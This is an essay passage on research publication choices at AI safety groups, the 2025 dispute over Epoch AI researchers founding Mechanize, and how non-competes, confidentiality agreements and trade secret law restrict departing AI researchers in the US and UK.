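Each row after the first changes only one estimate. The group should publish if the chance of adoption is above 40%, or if the chance that someone else publishes is above 62.5%. It can improve its estimate of adoption by asking developers whether they would use the method. The chance that someone else publishes is harder to estimate, because it depends on other people's unpublished work and on how often researchers make the same discovery independently. If the group can say only that this chance is between 20% and 90%, this estimate determines the result.

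However, the calculation assumes that the other publication would bring no safety benefit. If developers would be just as likely to adopt the method from that publication, the group should discount its own benefit by 50% as well. The comparison is then 1.5 against 4, and the chance that someone else publishes no longer affects the choice, because it reduces both sides equally. The group should publish only if the chance of adoption is above 80%. "Someone else will publish it anyway" is only a good argument for publishing if the other person is likely to miss the safety use. For example, a product team might report a cheaper training method without noticing that it could detect deception.

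The group could also show the finding only to developers' safety staff. Soares wanted MIRI to remain free to choose who saw its work. If limiting the audience halved the harm from acceleration without lowering the chance of adoption, the expected harm in the original example would fall from 4 to 2, and sharing would be better than silence. Halving the harm may be optimistic, though, since safety staff work alongside the people who build the models.

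### What safety groups do now

Much current safety research is public, and withholding by default has not become the norm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, is a journal paper on a field where Soares had urged some researchers to keep their work closed. Its many authors include people from METR, MATS, Goodfire and universities. One of its corresponding authors, Lee Sharkey, used to work at Conjecture, and at least one author has since joined Anthropic. Apollo Research has gone further by doing safety research jointly with OpenAI.

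According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI now prioritises policy and public communication over research because it thinks alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time. It wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) lists papers on technical governance, an introduction to AI risk and a book among MIRI's planned publications. An enforced halt would slow developers far more than withholding MIRI's research could, and MIRI has to explain its views in public to campaign for one.

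Developers withhold some safety-related research themselves. Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI development, and formally reviews difficult cases. He declined to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe, so outsiders cannot check how it applies the procedure or whether commercial interests affect it.

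The reply to the 2023 essay also favours deciding case by case. Its author publishes some ideas and withholds others, finds the decisions "super annoying and stressful", and does not expect to ever find out whether they were right.

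## Whether people who leave safety groups should be bound

A safety group can choose not to publish its findings, but the people who know them can still leave. In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit partly funded by donors worried about AI risk, founded a company that helps developers train more capable models. The move started an argument about what people who leave a safety group owe its donors and their former colleagues.

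The three were Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022 and was its associate director. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they said their company would produce the data and tests needed to automate work throughout the economy. They put the total pay of American workers at about $18 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large". They expected full automation to bring explosive growth and vast abundance, and wanted this to happen as soon as possible.

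Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces for AI models. A developer gives a model a task in one of these environments, such as fixing a bug in a program. Software in the environment grades the result, and the developer uses the grades as rewards in training, which makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Mechanize does not train models itself.

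This kind of environment is similar to what an evaluator builds. A developer can use the same realistic task and automatic grader to measure a model's ability or, by training the model on the task, to improve it. Epoch's staff had built tests for AI, so people understandably suspected that the new company would draw on their old work.

### The accusation and Barnett's reply

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement with "You are a traitor", as Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025). Another X user thought the news nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier model development.

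Many of the critics belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. By one critic's count, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $9 million. The critics accused the founders of accepting money meant for AI safety and then using what it had paid for to speed AI up. One critic also said that the funders wanted to slow AI down, but corrected this after others objected. The funders may only have wanted to understand AI progress without adding to it.

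Barnett replied that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI and used it to accelerate AI. He said Mechanize was a new company with its own investors, had no financial or operational ties to his earlier funding, and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had supported him did not mention slowing AI. Even if it had, he thought it absurd to expect an employee to follow a past funder's views for ever.

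A critic answered that the word "meaningful" left Barnett a lot of room. Barnett said nobody had produced evidence of wrongdoing, and that people were treating the accusation as credible until he disproved it. He had a point, because he could hardly prove he wasn't using something nobody had identified. But the critics had little chance of finding evidence, since any misuse would have happened inside a private company.

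It is still not known what information from Epoch, if any, the founders used. Their critics did not name any unpublished dataset or private conversation that helped Mechanize, or any contract or grant condition that the founders broke. One critic suspected that Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had helped him see that such a company could make money. That is likely, but Epoch published much of its work on those trends, so any reader could have drawn the same conclusion.

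### Whether Epoch was a safety organisation

The accusation depends partly on how Epoch had presented itself. Its critics pointed out that it had raised money and advertised jobs among effective altruists, most recently in December 2024, without warning that its staff might favour faster AI development. Someone who gave Epoch money or information on that basis could reasonably have assumed that its staff shared the usual worries about AI.

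Epoch's defenders thought it had never been a safety organisation. They believed it existed to find out what was happening in AI, and that it took no position on how dangerous AI was. Forecasts and benchmarks are also useful to people who want AI to go faster. The founders had also been open about their opinions. Barnett had argued for years against the standard case for AI risk, and Besiroglu and Erdil had expressed similar doubts on podcasts.

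Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, did not join Mechanize, though Epoch publicly wished the founders well. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he now supported faster development. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. He stressed that these were his own views and that his colleagues disagreed among themselves. He said people who disagreed with him also relied on Epoch, and gave the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

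Sevilla also said he wanted his family and friends to benefit from AI, and that a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to his older relatives. He would refuse a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He did not think the world faced that choice. Some critics thought the head of such an organisation should not favour his own family. A defender replied that Sevilla could not speed up AI for his relatives without speeding it up for everyone else, so his real disagreement with the critics was about how to weigh people alive now against people not yet born. This seems mostly right, though faster AI would benefit the old more than the young, who have more time to wait.

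Epoch was a safety group in the broad sense that it studied questions that bear on AI risk. But its staff had not joined a campaign to slow AI down, so it is hard to accuse them of deserting one.

### What became of Mechanize

Mechanize chose software engineering as its first target. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), its investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe. They put in $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million.

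*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a company of roughly 35 people, in August 2026. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to evaluate and develop its models, and would get a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. The following month, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than a dozen engineers had reportedly moved there too. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue its other business.

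In 2025, some people dismissed the worry about Mechanize because ambitious start-ups usually fail. That argument looks weaker now that Google, a leading developer, has hired Mechanize's staff to improve its models. The price of the deal does not show how much it will speed up AI progress, since Google could have bought training environments elsewhere or built its own.

### What the founders owed

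Nobody has shown that the founders promised not to do this kind of work. But people can have an obligation without a formal promise if they knowingly encourage others to rely on them. This argument is weak against Barnett, an employee who had made his scepticism plain. It is stronger against Besiroglu, who as a co-founder presumably had some say in how Epoch presented itself to donors. If he knew that donors misunderstood Epoch, he should have corrected them.

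Donors' expectations matter less if they got what they paid for. Open Philanthropy paid for research on AI trends, and Epoch delivered it. One critic compared the case to a young lawyer who is trained by an environmental group for several years and then takes a lucrative job with a logging company. Many people would think badly of that lawyer, and the group's donors would have reason to feel cheated. But every employee of an environmental group knows its cause, so a closer comparison might be a statistician who leaves a public body that measures deforestation. The same critic thought Barnett had probably done nothing wrong, but did not want others to conclude that leaving a safety group creates no obligations.

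Some of the anger had little to do with obligations of this kind. If selling training environments to developers is reckless, it is equally reckless for someone who has never worked at Epoch. A critic who believes this has good reason to oppose Mechanize, but doesn't need to call its founders traitors. To show that the founders had a special duty, the critic has to point to something they promised, led others to expect or learned in confidence.

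### Controls on hiring, grants and promotion

Several people suggested that forecasting and evaluation groups should be more careful about whom they hire. If a group screened applicants for their views on AI risk, the applicants would have to declare those views and, in effect, keep them. But applicants can lie to get the job, and their views can change later. Sevilla became more sceptical while running Epoch, so a test of his opinions at the start might not have predicted his later ones.

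Screening would do more damage to the forecasts. If a group hires only people who expect powerful AI soon and then forecasts the same, readers learn little more than whom it hired. An Epoch employee warned during the dispute that the AI safety community would create an intellectual bubble if it relied only on forecasts from committed safety advocates.

A group could reduce this danger by asking applicants only whether they want to speed AI up. People can think that AI is decades away and still think it dangerous, so the staff's forecasts would vary. But staff who all think acceleration is wrong would struggle to notice if their reasons were mistaken. Some critics suggested hiring people of any opinion and asking them to promise not to later found a company that speeds AI up. Someone who thinks faster AI would save lives has little reason to promise that. The group would therefore lose many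 of the people that the screening question would have excluded, though it could say that it had not rejected them for their beliefs.

Funders could attach conditions to their grants instead. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025, a long time in AI. One commenter asked whether an organisation whose outlook changes in the meantime should return its unspent funds. For example, a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre should probably not spend progressive donors' money on its new platform.

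A refund rule would not bind individual employees, who do not sign the grant agreement, so it would not have stopped anyone from founding Mechanize. It would also be hard to apply to Epoch, whose staff disagreed with one another and whose director said he spoke only for himself. And it could cover many more cases than its supporters intend. For example, the careers charity 80,000 Hours has shifted its focus towards AI, and some of its earlier donors may have preferred the old focus. Funders can avoid such disputes by giving shorter grants, but then staff have less security and the funder has more power over what they say.

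Grant conditions work better when they cover materials rather than opinions. For example, a funder can require a group to keep a set of test questions private and to ask permission before selling it. That condition is easy to understand, and an employee who takes the questions to a new company has clearly broken a rule.

Some people also suggested that Epoch should not have given Besiroglu so much influence. A group could keep people out of leadership if it doubted their judgement about which projects would do harm. This makes some sense, because a brilliant researcher may be bad at choosing projects. But the employee would have to accept a limit on their career because of what they believe, and the group would have to either explain the limit or hide it, both of which would be bad for morale. The limit would also have come too late at Epoch, where Besiroglu was associate director from the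 beginning. The people who suggested it were mainly worried that Epoch had taken on harmful projects, such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, but Epoch could have turned those projects down whoever was in charge.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for using its benchmarks. Payment would require little of the founders as individuals, and it would address an ordinary conflict of interest, since people should not take an employer's property when they leave. Barnett said Mechanize would not make substantial use of such material, so there may have been nothing to charge for. Former employees usually have no better access to a published benchmark than anyone else. Payment would also not satisfy someone who fears faster AI, because a developer that pays for a test can train on it just as effectively.

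### A norm on knowledge gained in confidence

The most promising proposal was a professional norm against misusing what people learn at a forecasting or evaluation group. Its supporters were concerned about trust. Forecasters often need candid information from people at developers and other safety groups, who will say less if they fear that the listener will use it to start a company. Other forecasters then get less information, even though they did nothing wrong.

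The norm could impose a narrow duty or a wide one. A narrow duty would cover particular facts learned in confidence, such as a developer's unannounced plans or the answers to a private test. Former employees could not disclose those facts or use them for their own profit, but could work for anyone. A wide duty would forbid former employees to use anything they had learned in ways that went against the aims of the people they learned it from.

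| What the person does | Narrow duty | Wide duty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a start-up the private test questions of a former employer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Leaves a forecasting group that wants to avoid acceleration and founds an AI company, using only general knowledge | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Leaves OpenAI and criticises its safety record, revealing no secrets | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Leaves Anthropic to check AI companies from outside, revealing no secrets | Allowed | Allowed only if it suits Anthropic |

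Under a narrow duty, a person must remember which facts they heard in confidence and leave them out of later work. It is often possible to prove that someone disclosed a fact, but seldom that they used it without saying so. A forecaster who avoids a training method after hearing in confidence that it failed may not even know themselves whether they would have avoided it anyway. The duty would still stop the clearest abuses, and most people would probably keep to it if they had agreed to it beforehand. The group would need to say what was confidential at the start of a conversation or a job.

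Mechanize's critics like the wide duty largely because it would cover the company's founding. But one participant in the dispute pointed out that it would also apply to people who left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. They learned how the company worked while it paid and trusted them, and many have since used that experience in ways OpenAI dislikes, such as criticising it in public or supporting tighter regulation. A rule that let Barnett use his experience only in ways that Epoch's safety-minded supporters approve of would also limit former OpenAI staff to uses that OpenAI approves of. This would protect AI companies from informed criticism.

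The same objection would apply to people the AI safety community admires, such as Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI when he left, and Joe Benton, who can use what he learned at Anthropic in his work at METR.

Some would answer that the two cases differ because criticising OpenAI makes the world safer and founding Mechanize makes it more dangerous. That may be true, but the duty would then come from the effects of the work, not from a breach of trust. When asked what the founders had misused, one critic replied that they were recklessly accelerating AI. A norm based on that judgement would bind only people who agreed with it. Mechanize's founders thought faster automation would make everyone richer, and OpenAI's managers presumably think their critics do harm.

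Supporters of the wide duty might reply instead that Epoch depended on charitable gifts, while OpenAI was protecting a business. Donors do give for a purpose, whereas investors mainly want a return. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors, and a nonprofit still controls it. If charitable money created a lasting duty of loyalty, early OpenAI employees would owe one too.

The better reply is to allow an exception for serious public danger, so that people could reveal even confidential facts when necessary to prevent grave harm. This would protect a former OpenAI employee who reports a concealed hazard, but not someone who takes private test questions to a start-up. The exception should apply only to the narrow duty of confidentiality, because most criticism of a company reveals no secret and should not need an exception.

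### Lawyers, doctors and officials

Supporters of a norm argued that many professions restrict how people use what they learn at work. Those restrictions are real precedents, but they mostly support the narrow duty.

In the United States, a lawyer must keep a client's secrets after the work has ended and may not use them against the client unless they have become generally known. A lawyer also may not change sides in the same dispute, or a closely related one, without the former client's consent. Outside those disputes, lawyers are free to oppose the causes they once served. The lawyer who moved from the environmental group to the logging company could normally keep the new job, but could not defend the company in a case they had advised the group on.

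American lawyers' rules go further in protecting this freedom, even though lawyers have perhaps the best-known duty of confidence of any profession. The rules generally forbid law firms from making lawyers promise not to practise after leaving, partly because such promises would limit clients' choice of lawyer. They also allow a lawyer to reveal a secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

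Doctors must keep their patients' information confidential even after leaving a hospital. But a doctor who has treated a thousand people with heart disease may use the skill gained from them at another hospital or at a drug company, because the patients have a claim only on the facts about themselves. The same rule in forecasting would protect what a researcher at a developer told Epoch in private, but would leave Epoch's staff free to use their understanding of AI trends.

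A forecaster's duty of loyalty is much less clear than a lawyer's or doctor's, which weakens these comparisons. Lawyers and doctors know who their client or patient is, and they learn the rules before anyone tells them a secret. A forecaster could owe loyalty to the donor, the employer, the people who supply information or the public that reads the forecasts, and these groups may want different things. A profession can settle this in advance, but AI forecasting had no settled code for the founders of Mechanize to break.

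Rules for officials who join industry also try to prevent the appearance of wrongdoing. A former American federal official may never represent another party before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they were personally and substantially involved. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old department. Former officials can usually take the new job straight away if they avoid the forbidden dealings. The rules apply without proof that an official has abused their position, which is useful when abuse is hard to detect.

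These rules suit an evaluator who wants to work for a developer whose models they have judged. They suit Epoch's forecasters less well, because Epoch could not approve a model or punish a company, so its staff had fewer favours to offer developers. A forecaster might still skew a forecast to please a future investor, but a waiting period after leaving would be an indirect way to prevent that.

### The freedom to choose one's work

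The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to free choice of employment. This matters especially to specialists, who may have spent ten years acquiring skills that only a few employers want. A ban on accelerating AI would rule out most of the best-paid jobs open to someone like Erdil, and perhaps some academic ones. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as accelerating AI. Mechanize sells training environments but trains no models, while some safety research makes models more useful.

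People can give up part of this freedom by agreement, and employees often do. Whether the law enforces such a promise is a separate matter. A restriction is fair only if the person knows about it before accepting the job, and if it covers a definite kind of work and ends on a definite date. Consent also means less when a few funders support most of the employers in a field, because a young researcher who refuses the terms at one safety group may find the same terms at the next.

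The dispute over Mechanize shows how hard it would be to choose the terms of a ban. Erdil said in April 2025 that he and Besiroglu would stay at Epoch for another month or so. If they had agreed not to work for a developer for a year after leaving, the ban would have ended around May 2026, before Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind. It also would not have stopped them from founding Mechanize, because Mechanize supplies developers but is not one. A ban that covered suppliers too would have delayed the company by a year, but it could also have covered a start-up that sells safety tests.

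A restriction would also be fair only if someone paid the people it kept from working in their own field. At a hypothetical salary of $300,000, paying three researchers for a year would cost $900,000. That is a tenth of the $9 million that Epoch reportedly received from Open Philanthropy, and it would only delay the researchers' move to a developer. Without pay, the restriction would be hardest on people with the least savings, and many good candidates would join a developer without working at a safety group first.

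People who are free to choose their work can still be criticised for their choice. Elmore was entitled to say that the founders had done something terrible, and others were entitled to stop sharing information with them. Social pressure of this kind requires no contract or salary. But it can also punish people for changing their minds, and staff who have seen a colleague called a traitor may keep their own doubts to themselves. That is a serious problem for a forecasting group, which needs its staff to say when they think the accepted view is wrong.

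Money creates the opposite pressure. A forecaster who comes to think that AI is safe and profitable can found a company or join one, while one who becomes more worried has no comparable reward. That prospect could influence people's judgement long before they leave. A group could require staff to disclose outside investments and to tell the director as soon as they start raising money for a company. It could then exclude them from any forecasts or confidential conversations that might affect the venture. These rules would apply only while the group employed them, so they could take any job afterwards. Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize, with its investors already in place, while they were still working at Epoch.

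## What employment contracts and trade secret law can and cannot restrict

The argument about Mechanize was mostly about moral obligations, which no court enforces. Employers can also bind people by contract, but which restrictions a court will enforce depends heavily on where the employee works. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where California law voids almost every promise not to work for a competitor. Google DeepMind is based in London, where a court may enforce the same promise for six months or even a year.

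### Five legal tools

Employers have five main legal tools against someone who leaves. The most common remedy is an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something.

| Tool | What it restrains | What the employer must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clause | Working for a competitor for a set time | The clause is valid and covers the new job | Injunction for the remaining time; sometimes damages |
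| Garden leave | Starting another job during a paid notice period | The contract allows it and the notice has not run out | Injunction until the notice ends, while pay continues |
| Non-solicitation clause | Recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients | The clause is valid and the person made the approach | Injunction; damages for lost business |
| Confidentiality agreement | Disclosing or using specified information | The agreement covers the information, and the person disclosed or used it or is about to | Injunction; damages; return of files |
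| Trade secret suit | Wrongfully taking, disclosing or using a trade secret | The information is valuable because it is secret, the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and the defendant wrongfully took, disclosed or used it | Injunction; damages; the defendant's profits |

Injunctions usually matter more than damages, because an employer can rarely show how much money it lost because a researcher started a new job in March rather than September. Courts also have to grant them quickly, since a six-month non-compete would normally expire before a full trial. A preliminary hearing therefore often decides the dispute.

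A trade secret suit is the only one of the five that does not depend on a promise. The owner can sue anyone who wrongfully takes or uses the secret, including a new employer that knew or should have known where the information came from. In the United States, the owner can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or similar state laws. Under the federal act, a judge can triple the damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. England adopted a similar definition of a trade secret in 2018, which applies alongside its older rules on breach of confidence.

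The owner of a claimed trade secret has to prove that the information was secret. In a case between two technology companies, the trial judge instead told jurors that the defendant had to prove it could have discovered the information lawfully. The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, ordered a new trial (Law360, *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*).

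Employers use non-disparagement clauses to stop criticism, which none of these tools is meant to do. OpenAI once imposed such clauses, and Google DeepMind's staff contested a lifelong one in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

### California's ban

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Its *Business and Professions Code § 16600* voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The legislature has since added that this applies to non-competes in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", so even a one-month ban on working for a single named rival is void.

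Most states other than California enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and area, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains. Judges in some of these states will narrow an excessive clause to make it reasonable. California judges refuse to, so employers there have one less reason to write a very broad clause in the hope that a court will enforce part of it.

Many employers have used non-competes even where they are void. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021), which surveyed 11,505 American workers, found that non-competes were about as common in states that did not enforce them as in states that did. An employee who doesn't know the law may obey a void clause. Under section 16600.5 of California's Business and Professions Code, in force since January 2024, an employer who signs a contract containing a void non-compete,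 or tries to enforce one, commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue.

The 2024 law also applies to contracts signed outside California. A year after it took effect, no California appeal court had ruled on how far this provision reaches, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A researcher who moved from Google DeepMind in London to a start-up in San Francisco might get help from a Californian judge, but Google would presumably go to an English court first.

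Non-solicitation clauses are weak in California too. Its courts have refused to enforce promises not to approach former customers. In 2018 a state appeal court voided a clause against recruiting former colleagues. The defendants were professional recruiters, though, so the decision may not protect people in other jobs.

Some restrictions on competing and recruiting are still enforceable. Someone who sells a business can give the buyer a valid non-compete. Employers can also forbid staff from competing with them while employed. Seyfarth describe a case in which a California court upheld an order against a company that had solicited another employer's fixed-term staff. A developer could therefore try to hire researchers for fixed terms, such as three years, though researchers with several offers might refuse.

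### The national ban that never took effect

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes across the country. A federal judge in Texas struck it down in August, about two weeks before it was due to take effect, partly because she found the FTC had no power to make it. The FTC appealed but dropped the appeal in September 2025. Some press reports about Google DeepMind's contracts nevertheless said that the United States had banned most non-competes.

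In the United States, state law still decides whether employers can enforce non-competes. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) includes Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, among its examples. At that time Washington had banned non-competes only for employees who earned less than about $123,000 a year, so the ban did not cover leading AI researchers, who earn far more.

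### Inevitable disclosure

An employer without a valid non-compete may argue that a former employee can't do the new job without using its secrets. American lawyers call this *inevitable disclosure*. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the argument against William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks and had taken a job at Quaker, the maker of Gatorade. PepsiCo had no proof that he had taken documents. The court thought he could hardly make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew, and upheld an order that kept him out of the job for several months. His lack of candour about the move also counted against him.

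The argument applies well to AI research because researchers can't forget which expensive experiments failed. But for the same reason, it could keep almost any good researcher from changing jobs.

California's courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In 2002 the lockmaker Schlage tried to use it against David Whyte, a vice-president who had joined its rival Kwikset. A state appeal court refused because this would in effect impose a non-compete that Whyte had never signed. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not bar someone from taking a job, and may place conditions on the job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know.

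A developer in San Francisco therefore needs evidence of something the employee did, such as copying files or sending documents to the new employer.

### xAI's suits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought two suits that show what counts as evidence. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files before he left. It also tried to stop him from sharing information about its chatbot, Grok. Konduparty (2026) reported in June 2026 that Li denied wrongdoing. The case appears to be unresolved.

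The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had poached employees and encouraged them to steal source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) adds that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced any theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

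Lin let xAI revise its complaint, then dismissed the new version on 15 June 2026 without allowing another revision. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. A developer that interviews an evaluator will naturally ask what they have worked on, and under this ruling the question alone does not make the developer liable.

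Both dismissals came before trial. Lin decided that xAI's allegations would not have been enough to support its claims even if true, so she did not have to determine what the engineers had told OpenAI. Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, summarised the February decision by saying that hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing its trade secrets.

Apple has made similar accusations against OpenAI over consumer hardware. It claims that OpenAI worked with former Apple employees to take confidential information, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information. A larger number of former employees proves little by itself, as xAI found. Apple's case would be stronger with evidence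 that its files reached OpenAI's managers or influenced a product.

### Confidentiality agreements that act as non-competes

A developer that can't use non-competes may write a very broad confidentiality agreement instead. If everything an employee learned about training large models is confidential, they may be unable to take another job training large models.

In 2020, a California appeal court refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement that it held would in effect bar Richard Brown from his profession for life. Brown had worked for TGS Management, an investment firm that traded with statistical methods. His contract defined confidential information so broadly that it covered practically anything he might use in trading securities. As Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California* points out, section 16600 covers every contract that restrains someone from lawful work, not just non-competes,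 so a confidentiality agreement can also be void under it.

*Beyond Trade Secrecy* (Hrdy and Seaman, 2024) argues that many confidentiality agreements cover much more than trade secrets and that courts should treat the broadest ones as non-competes. This objection is serious in AI, where an employee's general skills are hard to separate from the employer's secret methods. Brown also had to go to court to escape his contract. Someone with less money, or whose new employer wanted to avoid lawsuits, might have obeyed it.

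Employers can't list every secret when someone joins, because most don't exist yet. But they can exclude public information and general skills from the confidentiality agreement, and update a list of secret projects as work goes on. Conjecture's written lists of who knows each secret would help, since departing employees could check what they have to keep confidential.

### English law and Google DeepMind

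In England, a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. It must protect a legitimate interest, such as secrets or client relationships, and go no further than necessary. Reducing competition does not count as a legitimate interest. The Department for Business and Trade notes that courts would accept a non-compete longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

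Judges may delete part of a clause that is too wide, but they will not rewrite it. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered a six-month non-compete that would also have stopped Mary-Caroline Tillman, a former executive at a recruitment firm, from owning shares in a competitor. The court deleted the words "or interested" and left the rest in force.

English judges also accept a mild version of the argument behind inevitable disclosure. An employer can rarely tell whether a former employee is using its secrets, so a short ban on competing may be the only practical protection. Unlike Redmond, the employee in these cases agreed to the ban beforehand. Without such an agreement, former employees may use their general skill and knowledge, and must keep only trade secrets and similarly sensitive information confidential.

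Garden leave is easier to defend because the person is still employed on full pay. A judge will not force anyone to go back to work, but can forbid them to work elsewhere until their notice ends. The employer normally needs a clause allowing it to send the employee home, especially if the employee's skills would decline without practice. A judge may also shorten a long garden leave.

In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using six-month non-competes for some people who worked on its Gemini models and year-long ones for some senior researchers, and was paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff were contacting him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. He urged people not to sign such contracts. Google replied that its contracts were in line with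 the market and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

De Freitas worked for a competitor that wanted to hire these people, but the complaint is plausible. A researcher who spends a year away from AI returns to different models and methods, and a start-up may not be able to keep a job open that long. Paying researchers during the restriction makes it much fairer but solves neither problem. It also favours rich employers, since few small companies can afford to keep a hundred researchers idle as Google can.

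Long notice periods also delay people who are not joining a competitor. A DeepMind researcher who left for METR could probably ignore a non-compete that covered only competing businesses, but would still have to serve out their notice period.

### Reform in Britain

About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Many of these clauses would probably fail in court. But the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so an employee may obey a clause that is probably void rather than risk challenging it.

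The department's paper considers four options for non-competes: a complete ban, a maximum length, a ban below a certain salary, and a ban below that salary with a three-month limit above it. The choice makes a large difference in AI because many of the people whom developers most want to keep earn more than £125,140, one of the salaries the paper discusses. A ban below that salary would not cover them, while a three-month limit would shorten DeepMind's longest non-competes from twelve months to three. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, supports a salary threshold with a maximum length above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026).

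In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, many from AI companies, signed an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) reports their argument that no company wants to give up its restrictions while its competitors keep theirs. The signatories also warned that employers would turn to other restrictions if the government dealt only with non-competes. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects a ban to lead to more garden leave. Because garden leave is paid, this would still help people who now wait without pay, but it would do little for DeepMind's staff.

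On 9 October 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) quotes his speech, in which he called the clauses a "drag on innovation" but gave no scope or timetable for the legislation. Financial and consulting firms want him to adjust the rules but keep the clauses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

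Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that the autumn Budget gave employers little more clarity. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) pointed out that reform would need an act of Parliament. Until then, the existing test of reasonableness applies.

### What non-competes do to mobility, pay and innovation

The best studies use changes in the law, because companies that choose non-competes may differ from other companies in other ways. In 1985, for example, Michigan's legislature repealed an old ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while reforming competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patents to follow inventors from job to job before and after the change. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in other states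 that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for people with narrow technical specialities, which many AI researchers have. However, patents reveal a move only if the inventor files another patent at the new company.

By contrast, Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the ban raised mobility by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%. Hawaii has a small technology industry, so the same ban might have a different effect in London. But the results from the two states are consistent, so non-competes probably do keep some people from moving.

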